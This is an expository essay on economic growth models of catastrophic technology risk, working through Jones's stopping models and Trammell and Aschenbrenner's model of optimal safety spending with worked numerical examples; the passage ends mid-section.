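# Safety spending in growth models of catastrophic technology risk: how the option to mitigate changes optimal growth

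## The planner's problem: growth, catastrophe and the choice of safety effort

Models of economic growth usually treat new technology as a benefit because it lets people consume more. A smaller group of models also accounts for technologies that can kill, including a few that might kill everyone (the usual examples are nuclear weapons and engineered viruses). In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2010) compared technological progress to Russian roulette. Nearly every new idea makes people richer, but a tiny number cause massive loss of life, and a society has to decide whether to keep developing new ideas. In some of these models, the planner eventually stops progress altogether.

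A society can also protect itself without stopping technological progress, by giving up some consumption to make its technology safer. For example, it can ban a dangerous production process or fund the early detection of pandemics. The planner must work out how much consumption to give up, when to start, and whether having this option changes how fast technology should advance.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) defines a catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. The mathematics stays fairly simple because the model doesn't have to describe what happens afterward.

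### Hazard, survival and cumulative risk

The hazard rate, δ, is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. At a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, a civilization that has survived so far has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of suffering the catastrophe within the next year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the present-day hazard in their simulation at roughly this level, to match a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change that is often cited, though nobody has measured it. They leave natural dangers such as asteroids out of δ, citing an estimate that these come to less than one chance in 870,000 a year.

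Hazard rates add up over time, and their sum is the cumulative risk. The probability of survival is e to the minus this sum. A hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year for 100 years gives a cumulative risk of 0.1 and a survival probability of about 0.905, or about a 9.5 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance is below 10 percent because each year's hazard applies only if the world has survived until then. The gap between cumulative risk and the probability of catastrophe widens as the sum grows. In an example from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to 0.12 and means about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers a hazard of 1 percent a year for 40 years, which leaves a survival probability of about 0.67. Cumulative risk can exceed 1, and a value of 3 means a 95 percent chance of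 catastrophe.

Over an unlimited future, any constant hazard rate, however small, adds up to infinity, so the probability of surviving forever is zero. Long-run survival requires a hazard rate that falls fast enough. If the rate starts at 0.1 percent a year and halves every century, the cumulative hazard over the whole future is only about 0.14, and civilization survives with a probability of about 87 percent. If the rate instead falls to a half of its starting value after one century, a third after two, a quarter after three, and so on, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is still about 63 percent, but the cumulative hazard grows without limit and the catastrophe eventually happens.

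### What the planner wants

In these models, a single imaginary planner chooses for everyone to maximize expected utility over time. The planner discounts the future at a rate ρ, so utility t years from now counts e^(−ρt) times as much as the same utility today. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use ρ = 2 percent in their simulation, so a benefit a century away counts about 14 percent as much as the same benefit today. The discount rate can represent impatience, unavoidable natural risks, or both.

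Utility depends on consumption, C, through a function that economists use in many other settings:

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ), or log C when γ = 1.

Death and a consumption level of 1 both have a utility of zero, so C measures consumption as a multiple of the level at which life is worth no more than death. The curvature of utility, γ, determines how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, and much depends on whether it is above 1.

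| Consumption | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 4.32 | 2.30 | 1.37 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 6.94 | 3.00 | 1.55 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 18.00 | 4.61 | 1.80 | 0.99 |
| Ceiling | none | none | 2 | 1 |

Utilities can be compared only within a column, because the units differ from one γ to the next. When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling of 1/(γ−1). With γ = 2, doubling consumption from 10 to 20 raises utility only from 0.90 to 0.95, and further growth can add no more than another 0.05. With logarithmic utility, every doubling adds 0.69. Jones points out in his 2023 paper that even if AI fulfilled the most extravagant hopes and made consumption infinite, utility would still be finite when γ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concentrate on this case, partly because they think the empirical estimates support it, and use γ = 1.5 in their simulation.

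Jones writes the function slightly differently, adding a constant chosen so that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption, based on US figures of roughly $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 for consumption per person. With γ = 2, the average American is then at C = 7 in the units above, and life is worth no more than death at about $5,700 of consumption a year. That threshold is hard to take literally, since many people live on less. With logarithmic utility, the same calibration puts it at about $100. In 2010 Jones set aside consumption below the threshold because he thought the threshold very low for plausible parameters, but this seems premature at γ = 2. The function is probably best read as a description of rich societies getting richer, and as less reliable at low consumption.

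In rich societies, the value of life rises faster than consumption. With γ = 2, doubling American consumption would raise the value of a year of life from 6 times consumption to 13 times. Jones gives the example of someone who already eats sushi for lunch, dinner and a midnight snack. Having it for breakfast too would add little, and that person would gain more from extra days on which to eat it.

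The planner also needs a figure for everything that a catastrophe would destroy. This is the value of the future, v, the expected discounted utility from now on:

v = ∫ e^(−ρs) · S(s) · u(C(s)) ds,

where s runs from zero to infinity and counts years from today, and S(s) is the probability of surviving that long. If consumption and the hazard rate never change, the integral reduces to v = u(C)/(ρ + δ). Take C = 10, γ = 2, ρ = 2 percent and δ = 0.1 percent. Then v = 0.90/0.021, or about 43. Removing the hazard completely and for ever would raise v only to 45.

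If the hazard remains, civilization is certain to end eventually. Yet this planner would value removing it permanently at about 5 percent of the future, because nearly nine-tenths of v comes from the next hundred years. The planner's optimal path is therefore not the safest one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that in their model the optimal and safest paths never quite coincide.

### Giving up consumption, and the two limits

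Safety effort enters through one equation:

C = A · x.

Here A is the technology level, the most that people could consume if they gave up nothing for safety. The consumption share x, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of A they consume, and the rest, 1 − x, goes to mitigation. At x = 1 there is no mitigation, and at x = 0.9 a tenth of potential consumption goes to lowering the hazard rate.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner count both direct spending and consumption lost to bans as mitigation, so the real-world total is hard to estimate. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk as of 2020. They consider this far too low for their purposes because it omits the cost of regulation and the many efforts against catastrophe that also aim to prevent smaller disasters.

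A lower x lowers the hazard rate. Modelers make different assumptions about how the hazard rate responds to economic growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of AI and extinction risk, uses two cautious assumptions in its numerical work. In the first, the hazard rate rises with the logarithm of consumption, so exponential growth raises it by the same amount each year. In the second, it rises with consumption but stays below a fixed maximum.

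A cut in x reduces utility today but also lowers the chance of losing v. The benefit is the fall in the hazard rate multiplied by v.

In an invented example, γ is again 2, ρ is 2 percent and the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year at x = 1. The technology level, A, stays at 10, and each 1 percent cut in consumption lowers the hazard rate by about 2 percent. The first such cut lowers utility by about 0.00101 units a year. It also lowers the hazard rate by 0.00002, which at v = 43 is worth about 0.00086 units a year, so the cut isn't worth making. The planner would accept more danger in exchange for consuming more than A, but consumption can't exceed A. The constraint x ≤ 1 therefore binds, and the planner makes no safety effort.

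If the technology level A is 20 and everything else is unchanged, a 1 percent cut in consumption lowers utility by only 0.0005, because richer people miss it less, while the resulting reduction in risk is worth 0.0009. The planner therefore cuts consumption until the loss from a further cut would equal the gain, at about x = 0.82. In this example, safety effort becomes worthwhile once A passes 11.5.

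When the optimal safety effort lies between its limits, its marginal cost equals its marginal benefit. When the best unconstrained choice lies outside a limit, the planner chooses that limit, and marginal cost and benefit remain unequal. Small changes in cost or benefit then have no effect on the planner's choice. At A = 10, for example, a future worth 10 percent more would raise the benefit of the cut in risk to about 0.00094, still below its cost, so the planner would continue to spend nothing on safety.

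Results that require the two sides to be equal fail in such cases. For this reason, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which studies how AI developers divide their computing power, restricts one of its propositions to cases where the relevant choices lie strictly between their limits. The proposition does not extend across a binding minimum for safety or a binding cap on capacity.

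The full-effort limit, at the other end, is x = 0, where society puts all of its resources into safety. This limit never binds in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. They explain this briefly by saying that zero consumption would be infinitely bad, which is true when γ is 1 or more. When γ = 0.5, utility at zero consumption is only −2, but the limit still never binds, because the marginal utility of consumption becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero, while the marginal benefit of safety spending stays finite.

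When safety competes with something people can do without, however, full safety effort is a real possibility, and the ceiling on effort can matter. For example, an AI developer can stop research into stronger models for a while. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* allows for such a pause, during which safety research continues.

### State risk and transition risk

State risk comes from having a technology and builds up for as long as the technology exists. Nuclear arsenals are an example, since every year with them carries some chance of a war. Transition risk comes from developing a new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in slides for *Existential Risk and Growth*, give the example of building an AI whose impact is unknown but immediate.

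The philosopher Nick Bostrom seems to have originated the distinction between state risk and transition risk (also called step risk) in his book *Superintelligence*, according to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*. State risk accumulates over time. At 0.1 percent a year, it adds 0.02 to cumulative risk over twenty years and 0.04 over forty. Transition risk comes from a particular event, such as a single experiment with a 1 percent chance of disaster. The experiment is equally risky this year or in ten years, unless somebody uses the delay to make it safer.

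A single technology can pose both state and transition risks. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* includes both for AI, with a hazard per month from having a model of a given capability in use and a hazard per unit of capability gained from training a stronger one. The EA Forum page links state risks mainly with nature and transition risks with human activity. That fits asteroids and perhaps AI, but nuclear arsenals are a state risk that people created.

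Economists can agree on all these tools and still disagree about how fast technology should advance. Their models part ways on four questions:

1. What is the safety choice? It may be consumption given up, as in C = A · x, or scientists or computing power moved to safety work.
2. What limits does the choice have at no effort and at full effort, and does the planner ever reach them?
3. At which threshold, in the curvature of utility for instance or in how strongly the hazard rate responds to effort, does the choice change the conclusion?
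4. What does it do to the best pace of progress?

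## Jones's models without mitigation: when a planner stops progress

If a society can't make its technology safer, the consumption share x stays at 1 and the only protection against catastrophe is to stop developing more technology. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has twice studied whether to stop, first for technology in general and later for AI. In both models, a planner whose utility is curved enough eventually halts progress permanently.

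### The Russian roulette model

In *Life and Growth*, which came out in a journal in 2016, Jones begins with generations that each live for one period and make one decision, whether to do research. Research usually works, and consumption then rises by a fixed percentage, g. With a small probability, π, it causes a disaster that kills the generation before it can consume anything. A generation that does no research keeps the consumption level it inherited and runs no risk. Research is therefore worthwhile when

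(1 − π) · u(C(1 + g)) > u(C).

For small gains and small risks, this comes close to a simpler condition, g/π > L(C), where

L(C) = u(C) / (u′(C) · C).

Here u′(C) is the marginal utility of consumption, and L is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. L is about 6 for the United States today. For the planner's utility function, L equals (C^(γ−1) − 1)/(γ − 1), or log C when γ = 1.

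The ratio g/π, growth per unit of risk, is constant, but L depends on consumption. When γ is 1 or more, L rises without limit as consumption grows, so research eventually stops being worth the risk. When γ is below 1, L can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), and research continues forever if g/π is above that limit.

When γ = 2, utility cannot exceed 1. If research has a 0.2 percent chance of killing everyone, its expected utility is therefore at most 0.998, however much it adds to consumption. A generation with C = 500 already has a utility of 0.998 for certain, so it would refuse even infinite wealth at this risk. If a success adds only 2 percent to consumption, research stops at about C = 10.8.

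### The stopping level

Trammell and Aschenbrenner restate the model in continuous time and treat the disaster as the permanent end of civilization. The hazard rate becomes

δ = δ̄ · (growth rate of A),

where δ̄ is a fixed number that plays the part of π. With δ̄ = 0.1, every 1 percent gain in technology carries a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, whether it takes a week or a decade. All of this is transition risk, and a society that stops developing technology is perfectly safe.

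Consider a planner who stops at technology level A and consumes it for ever. Nothing threatens this future, so its value is v = u(A)/ρ. One more small unit of technology would raise v by u′(A)/ρ. It would also bring a chance δ̄/A of losing all of v. At the stopping level, Â, the gain and the expected loss are equal:

u′(Â)/ρ = (δ̄/Â) · u(Â)/ρ.

The discount rate ρ appears on both sides and cancels. Rearranging gives L(Â) = 1/δ̄, and for γ above 1 this means

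Â = ((δ̄ + γ − 1)/δ̄)^(1/(γ−1)).

With δ̄ = 0.1, progress stops at Â = 36 when γ = 1.5, at 11 when γ = 2, and at about 4.6 when γ = 3.

When γ = 2 and A = 10, a 1 percent gain in technology adds 0.001 to utility in every future year. Utility is 0.90, so the 0.1 percent risk lowers expected utility by 0.0009 a year, and the planner goes ahead. At A = 12, the added utility falls to 0.00083 and the expected loss rises to 0.00092, so the planner refuses.

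Safer technology raises the stopping level but does not remove it. If δ̄ is 0.01, the planner stops at 101 times the consumption at which life is barely worth living when γ = 2, and at about 14 times when γ = 3. As Jones points out, growth also ends under logarithmic utility. The stopping level is then e^(1/δ̄), which is about 22,000 when δ̄ = 0.1 and has 44 digits when δ̄ = 0.01, so for small risks it is too high to matter much in practice.

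The discount rate does not affect where the planner stops because the planner never has to trade one date against another. A society that grows from A₀ to A survives with probability (A/A₀)^(−δ̄), however fast it grows. Expected utility at any date is this probability times u(A), so it depends only on the technology level reached by then, and it peaks at Â. The planner therefore wants to be at Â at every date. For the same reason, Jones's generations, which care only about themselves, stop at essentially the same level as a planner who cares about the whole future.

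If research costs nothing, the planner should therefore advance as fast as possible to Â and then stop. Each step is equally dangerous at any speed, so going slowly before Â would only delay the benefits.

The abrupt stop comes from this setup. In the 2010 draft of *Life and Growth*, Jones let each generation choose its own growth rate and made the death rate proportional to it. One large increase in consumption is then more dangerous than several small ones that reach the same level, so growth fades gradually. With γ = 2 and a death rate of 0.1 times the growth rate, a society starting at C = 1 would multiply its consumption by 3.7 in one generation, then raise it by 78 percent, 31 percent and 14 percent in the next three. Consumption would approach 11, the same level as before.

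Curvature also determines whether civilization can last. With γ = 0.5, the planner never stops as long as δ̄ is below 0.5, so cumulative risk grows without limit as technology advances, and the catastrophe eventually happens. With γ = 2 and δ̄ = 0.1, going from A = 1 to A = 11 carries a total cumulative risk of 0.24, or about a 21 percent chance of catastrophe, and there is no further risk after that.

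### Running a dangerous AI

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when a society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In the 2023 working-paper version, Jones starts with one choice, the number of years, T, for which society runs a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate g and carries a hazard rate δ. Jones treats all the growth and all the danger as happening at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount for ever. The planner maximizes

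e^(−δT) · u(C₀e^(gT)) / ρ,

where C₀ is consumption today. This is the Russian roulette problem again, with δ̄ = δ/g, and the planner switches the AI off when L(C) = g/δ.

Jones sets g at 10 percent a year, five times the American average over the past 150 years, and δ at 1 percent, a figure he calls "completely made up". This makes δ̄ 0.1, and society runs the AI until the value of a year of life rises from 6 to 10 years' consumption. The table shows the results for an average American. Jones didn't calculate the case γ = 1.5, but it follows from his formula.

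| γ | C today | C at the stop | Increase in consumption | Years of use | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 403 | 22,026 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 16 | 36 | 2.25-fold | 8.1 | 8% |
| 2 | 7 | 11 | 1.57-fold | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 1.27-fold | 2.4 | 2% |

Under logarithmic utility, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction in return for a 55-fold rise in living standards. But if the hazard rate is 2 percent a year instead of 1 percent, g/δ is only 5. A year of American life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on. With 10 percent growth, the planner starts the AI only if the hazard rate is below about 1.7 percent. Curvature affects how long the AI runs but not whether the planner starts it, because Jones fixes L at 6 today for every value of γ.

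A model with a single planner also leaves out disagreement within a society. Jones notes that poorer people would be more willing to take such gambles, because extra consumption is worth more to them. Americans with the same preferences would therefore vote differently depending on how much they consume. With γ = 2 and a hazard rate of 2 percent, someone consuming less than about $34,000 a year would want to run the AI for a while, but the average American, who consumes $40,000, would not.

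### Risk cut-offs and longer lives

The simple model overstates the benefit of AI in one respect, because it assumes no growth without AI. In his second model, Jones compares AI with ordinary growth of 2 percent a year. Adopting AI brings an immediate, one-time risk of extinction. If humanity survives, consumption grows at 10 percent a year for ever, or becomes infinite at once in what Jones calls a singularity. The cut-off is the largest one-time risk the planner would accept.

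AI may also help people live longer. Jones starts from a death rate of 1 percent a year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years, and considers an AI that halves it. His cut-offs are:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity | Singularity, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

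Jones's planner discounts the future at an effective 2 percent a year, half of it because people die. In the row for γ = 2, the value of the future, v, is 46.4 without AI. Growth of 10 percent raises it to 48.8, so the planner would accept a risk of up to 1 − 46.4/48.8, or 4.9 percent. Infinite consumption raises v only to 50, because utility is already close to its ceiling. Halving the death rate lowers the effective discount rate to 1.5 percent. Together with 10 percent growth, this raises v to 65.4, because longer lives add years of nearly maximal utility.

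If γ is 1 or less, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption. Jones finds this implication unappealing, and it seems a good reason not to rely on logarithmic utility for gambles of this size.

The discount rate matters a lot in this second model because the benefits arrive over time. When Jones lowers the effective discount rate from 2 percent to 0.55 percent, the singularity cut-off at γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI does not improve health. If AI halves the death rate, the cut-off rises from 30 to 91 percent. The effective rate with AI is then only 0.05 percent, so a society with longer lives values its future about eleven times as highly as one without them. I would put little weight on the 91 percent figure, because it comes from a sum so close to diverging that small changes in the discount rate change it greatly.

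 Jones's birth rate also stays fixed, so longer lives mean a larger population, and the planner counts every additional person in full.

*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post, shows how much the cut-off depends on that last assumption. If AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, the cut-off is 52 percent for a planner who counts people in full. It falls to 36 percent if the planner values population logarithmically, and to 8 percent with a more sharply curved function. Jones's planner also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people see extinction as worse, a view that would lower the acceptable risk.

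### When the risk of a step depends on speed

The stopping rule relies on the hazard rate being exactly proportional to the speed of development. To relax this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the hazard rate without mitigation as

δ = δ̄ · A^α · Ȧ^ζ,

where Ȧ is the amount by which the technology level rises per year. The elasticity α is the percentage change in the hazard rate when the technology level is 1 percent higher, and ζ is the percentage change when development is 1 percent faster. Jones's models correspond to α = −1 and ζ = 1.

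A different α changes the stopping level but not the rule, as long as α + γ is positive. With α = 0, for example, each doubling of technology is twice as dangerous as the one before. In that case, if γ = 2 and δ̄ = 0.1, the planner stops at 3.7 instead of 11.

Changing ζ does more damage. At speed Ȧ, a society takes 1/Ȧ years to gain one unit of technology, so the risk per unit is

δ̄ · A^α · Ȧ^(ζ−1).

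At ζ = 1, this expression does not depend on speed, so each step carries a fixed risk that the planner can accept or refuse.

If ζ is below 1, faster progress makes each step safer. With ζ = 0.5, going four times as fast doubles the hazard rate but takes a quarter of the time, which halves the risk. Fast enough progress carries almost no risk, so the planner never wants to stop. There is also no best path, because a larger and faster jump is always better than a smaller one. Adding research costs fixes this only if they rise steeply enough with speed. Otherwise the planner does better by alternating rapidly between bursts and pauses than by progressing steadily.

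If ζ is above 1, growing more slowly makes each step safer. With ζ = 2, growing at a tenth of the speed cuts the hazard rate to a hundredth but makes each step take ten times as long, so the total risk of a step falls to a tenth. Some pace of growth is slow enough to be worthwhile, however rich society is. Suppose γ = 2 and the hazard rate is 5 times the square of the growth rate, which gives 0.2 percent a year at 2 percent growth. A planner at A = 11 who expected to stop growth soon afterward would still choose to grow at 1 percent a year until then. At A = 101, the same planner would choose 0.1 percent.

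Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the optimality of stopping "knife-edge", since any departure from ζ = 1 overturns it. This is mathematically correct, but in practice the change near ζ = 1 is gradual. At ζ = 0.9, cutting the risk of a step to a tenth requires going ten billion times as fast, which no society could do. At ζ = 1.1, it requires going ten billion times as slowly, which is hard to distinguish from stopping. Jones's rule therefore remains a reasonable approximation when ζ is close to 1 and the range of feasible speeds is limited, but it fails badly at values such as 0.5 or 2.

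Whether ζ is close to 1 depends on how dangerous experiments interact. A value of 1 fits if the risk of each experiment doesn't depend on how many others are under way. A higher value seems plausible if people learn from one experiment how to make the next one safer, and rushing leaves them no time to learn.

### Stopping as the only form of safety

Neither the roulette model nor the AI models include any way to make a given step less dangerous. Jones lists this among the omissions in his AI paper and says that investments in safety might lower the risk, and that it could be worth delaying AI until they do. A richer model in *Life and Growth* adds research that saves lives, and in that model consumption growth slows but does not stop.

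Leaving out mitigation matters most at the stopping level, where the planner gives up all future growth because the next step is slightly too dangerous. With γ = 2 and δ̄ = 0.1, a planner who has stopped at A = 11 would permanently give up as much as a quarter of potential consumption to halve the risk of every further step. These models fix x at 1, so the planner can't make that trade.

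## Giving up consumption to make existing technology safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the planner give up consumption for safety. In their main model, the technology level A grows at a constant rate g whatever the planner does, and the planner decides only how much of A to consume at each date. The danger is state risk, so a society that stopped progressing would still face the same hazard rate every year until the catastrophe happened.

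The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β,

where δ̄ is the hazard rate at A = 1 with no mitigation. The elasticity α means the same as before. The new elasticity, β, measures the effect of safety effort: if society cuts x by 1 percent, the hazard rate falls by about β percent.

### Three restrictions on the hazard rate

Trammell and Aschenbrenner require α to be positive, so at any given x, new technology adds danger. They thereby concede a point to pessimists, who think technology has made the world more dangerous and will continue to do so unless policy changes.

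They also require β to be above 1, which gives safety effort diminishing returns. With β = 2, cutting x from 100 to 90 percent removes 19 percent of the unmitigated hazard, while cutting it from 20 to 10 percent removes only 3 percent of that hazard.

The restriction that matters most is that β must be above α. Since x = C/A, the hazard rate is also

δ = δ̄ · A^(α−β) · C^β.

With α = 1 and β = 2, this becomes δ̄C²/A. A society that froze its consumption and put every later gain in technology into safety would halve its hazard rate each time A doubled. If β equals α, the hazard rate does not depend on A, and society can lower it only by consuming less. If β is below α, the hazard rate rises as A grows even when consumption is frozen. Society could then contain it only by letting consumption fall toward zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilization.

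This restriction is easy to accept for dangers that come from using a technology, because a government can ban a production process or pay for inspections, and a richer society can afford more of both. It is harder to accept for dangerous knowledge that is cheap to use, such as how to make a pathogen, because people would still have that knowledge however much consumption society gave up.

The philosopher David Thorstad raised a related objection to Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the model. According to a forum summary of his paper, he argued that the model treats consumption as the source of existential risk, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model answers him, because A now raises the hazard rate directly. That seems only partly right, because better technology still lowers the hazard rate in this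 model when consumption is held fixed, and someone who shares Thorstad's worry could deny that β is above α.

### When safety effort begins

Suppose the planner considers a small increase in x. Utility rises by A^(1−γ) · x^(−γ) for each unit of x. The hazard rate rises by δ̄ · β · A^α · x^(β−1), and each unit of hazard costs v, the value of the future. The planner wants to raise x as long as

A^(1−γ) · x^(−γ) > δ̄ · β · A^α · x^(β−1) · v.

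The probability of having survived until now would multiply both sides, so it cancels. The no-effort limit binds if the gain is at least as large as the cost at x = 1, which gives the condition for no mitigation:

A^−(α+γ−1) ≥ δ̄ · β · v.

When γ is above 1, growth makes this condition harder to meet for three reasons. First, a 1 percent cut in consumption reduces utility by less as people get richer, which accounts for the γ − 1 in the exponent. Second, the same percentage cut in x removes more danger because the hazard rate is higher, which accounts for the α. Third, v rises over time, because a society that starts with better technology can choose the same hazard rates as before and consume more at every date, so its future is worth more.

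The left side therefore falls while the right side rises, and they cross once, at a date that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call t*. Before t*, x = 1. After t* the planner equates the two sides of the first inequality, which gives

x = (δ̄ · β · A^(α+γ−1) · v)^(−1/(β+γ−1)).

From then on x falls steadily toward zero, but never reaches it.

### Why the hazard rate rises and then falls

Before t*, the hazard rate rises at α times the growth rate of technology. To see what happens afterward, multiply both sides of the planner's condition by x. This gives

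C^(1−γ) = β · δ · v.

The left side is the utility lost from a proportional cut in consumption, and the right side is the value of the safety it buys. Rearranging,

δ = C^(1−γ) / (β · v).

Consumption keeps growing after t*, but more slowly than technology. With γ above 1, the numerator therefore falls while v rises, so the hazard rate starts to fall as soon as safety effort begins.

Economists call such a rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who suggested in the 1950s that inequality rises and then falls as a country develops. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call theirs an "existential risk Kuznets curve". In their account, safety is a luxury that a society rationally goes without while it is poor and buys in quantity once it is rich. This could explain why the present might be unusually dangerous, since people are now rich enough to be able to destroy themselves but not yet rich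 enough to spend much on preventing it.

For γ above 1, the long-run growth rates are:

- consumption share: −g · (α + γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1)
- consumption: g · (β − α)/(β + γ − 1)
- hazard rate: −g · (β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1)

The discount rate ρ doesn't appear in any of them. An impatient planner starts later and tolerates more danger at each date, but the hazard rate eventually falls just as fast. With the parameters of the simulation below, halving the discount rate would eventually lower the hazard rate at each date by about 43 percent.

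### A simulation from 1949 onward

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with ρ = g = 0.02, γ = 1.5, α = 1, β = 2, δ̄ = 0.00012 and A = 2 in year 0. Year 0 can represent 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, so year 75 is the present. In year 75, a year of life is worth about four times a year's consumption. This is somewhat less than in Jones's calibration for the United States, because the planner also acts for less wealthy countries with dangerous technology.

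The values of ρ, γ and g are central estimates from macroeconomics. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the other values partly to match a present-day hazard rate of about 0.1 percent and partly to make the graph clear, with a peak near year 100. The date of the peak is therefore an input to the simulation, not a forecast.

The table shows approximate values that follow from their equations.

| Year | Technology level A | Consumption share x | Consumption C | Hazard rate per year |
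|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.02% |
| 75 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.11% |
| 100 | 15 | 1 | 15 | 0.18% |
| 150 | 40 | 0.54 | 22 | 0.14% |
| 200 | 109 | 0.29 | 32 | 0.11% |
| 300 | 807 | 0.08 | 68 | 0.07% |
| 400 | 5,962 | 0.03 | 149 | 0.04% |

In year 75, a 1 percent cut in consumption would reduce utility by about 0.0033 units a year. It would also lower the hazard rate by 2 percent, or about 0.00002, but with v at about 70, that is worth only 0.0015 units, so the planner spends nothing on safety. By year 100, the utility loss from the same cut has fallen to 0.0026 and the benefit has risen to match it, so the planner starts spending on safety.

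Fifty years after t*, society gives up almost half of its potential consumption, and by year 400 it gives up more than 97 percent. Consumption still grows throughout, because A grows faster than x shrinks, and in year 400 it is about 17 times today's level. In the long run x falls by 1.2 percent a year, consumption grows by 0.8 percent and the hazard rate falls by 0.4 percent.

In this simulation, a civilization that has reached year 75 has about a 65 percent chance of surviving forever. The corresponding cumulative risk is 0.43, and less than a tenth of it comes before the hazard rate peaks, about a generation later. About half comes after year 240, because the hazard rate falls by only 0.4 percent a year after the peak and so takes 170 years to halve.

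Mitigation still greatly improves the chance of survival. If x stayed at 1 while technology kept growing, the hazard rate would reach almost 10 percent a year by year 300, and a civilization alive today would have less than a 1 percent chance of lasting that long. With optimal mitigation, the chance is about 77 percent.

The result that the planner spends nothing on safety today depends on setting β = 2. Trammell and Aschenbrenner estimate that β is above 80 for well-targeted safety spending, and with a value like that the planner would already be spending on safety.

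### Why the planner no longer wants to stop

Jones's planner reaches a technology level beyond which the next step isn't worth its risk. Here there is no such level. Offered better technology at no cost, the planner can always keep consumption where it was and put the whole gain into safety. Because β is above α, this lowers the hazard rate. The planner is better off than before, and choosing the best x can only improve on that. So the planner always prefers faster technological growth, whatever the curvature of utility. (In this model faster growth generally also lowers the total chance of catastrophe, if that chance is below 100 percent to begin with.)

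If the same planner could not mitigate (x fixed at 1 in the simulation) but could freeze technology at any level, it would eventually do so. The value of the future with technology frozen at A is u(A)/(ρ + δ̄A), which is highest at about A = 24, a level the simulated economy reaches in year 125. The planner would stop there and accept a hazard rate of 0.29 percent a year forever, which leaves about a 5 percent chance of surviving another thousand years. Being able to give up consumption for safety removes the reason to stop and makes lasting survival possible.

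### Why survival requires γ above 1

The planner's condition, δ = C^(1−γ)/(βv), also determines whether civilization can last. In the long run, consumption grows exponentially for every γ, so the answer depends on how fast v grows.

When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so v stays below 1/(ρ(γ − 1)), which is 100 in the simulation. As v approaches this limit, C^(1−γ) and the hazard rate both keep shrinking exponentially, so cumulative risk is finite.

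When γ is below 1, the value of the future grows in proportion to C^(1−γ), and so does the utility people lose by giving up a given share of their consumption. The two effects cancel. Richer people would lose more in a catastrophe, but they still value further consumption enough that they never push the hazard rate toward zero. With γ = 0.5 and the simulation's other parameters, the hazard rate settles at 0.5 percent a year, and civilization then lasts another 200 years on average.

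Logarithmic utility gives an intermediate result. The value of the future grows linearly, so the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, and with these parameters it approaches 1/t itself. It would be about 0.1 percent in year 1,000 and 0.01 percent in year 10,000. This decline is too slow for long-run survival, because a civilization that reached year 1,000 would have about a one in ten chance of reaching year 10,000, and the same chance again of reaching year 100,000.

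Long-run survival therefore has a positive probability only if γ is above 1. In Jones's Russian roulette model, γ = 1 is also enough, because the planner eventually stops.

Crossing the threshold makes a sharp difference only over an infinite future. At γ = 1.1, the hazard rate eventually falls by about 0.1 percent a year and takes more than 700 years to halve. At γ = 3, it falls by 1 percent a year. A civilization with γ just above the threshold could easily be destroyed before the hazard rate had fallen much.

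Economists infer γ from how people save, work and take risks at ordinary incomes. The survival result needs γ to stay above 1 at hundreds or thousands of times those incomes, and there are no data on whether it does.

### If the first safety measures are very effective

In the basic model, the hazard rate rises only while society makes no safety effort. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that this is unappealing, since both the danger and the effort seem to have grown over the past century. The model behaves this way because the first unit of safety effort has only a limited benefit, which a poor society can rationally forgo.

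They therefore try a hazard function in which the first unit is extremely effective:

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β · (1 − (1 − x)^ε)/x, with ε between 1/2 and 1.

When no consumption is given up (x = 1), the extra factor is 1, so the hazard rate is the same as under the original function. But the curve is vertical there, so the reduction in hazard per unit of consumption given up grows without limit as the sacrifice approaches zero. With ε = 0.6 and β = 2, giving up 0.1 percent of consumption removes 1.7 percent of the hazard, compared with 0.2 percent under the original function. Giving up 1 percent removes 7 percent, compared with 2 percent.

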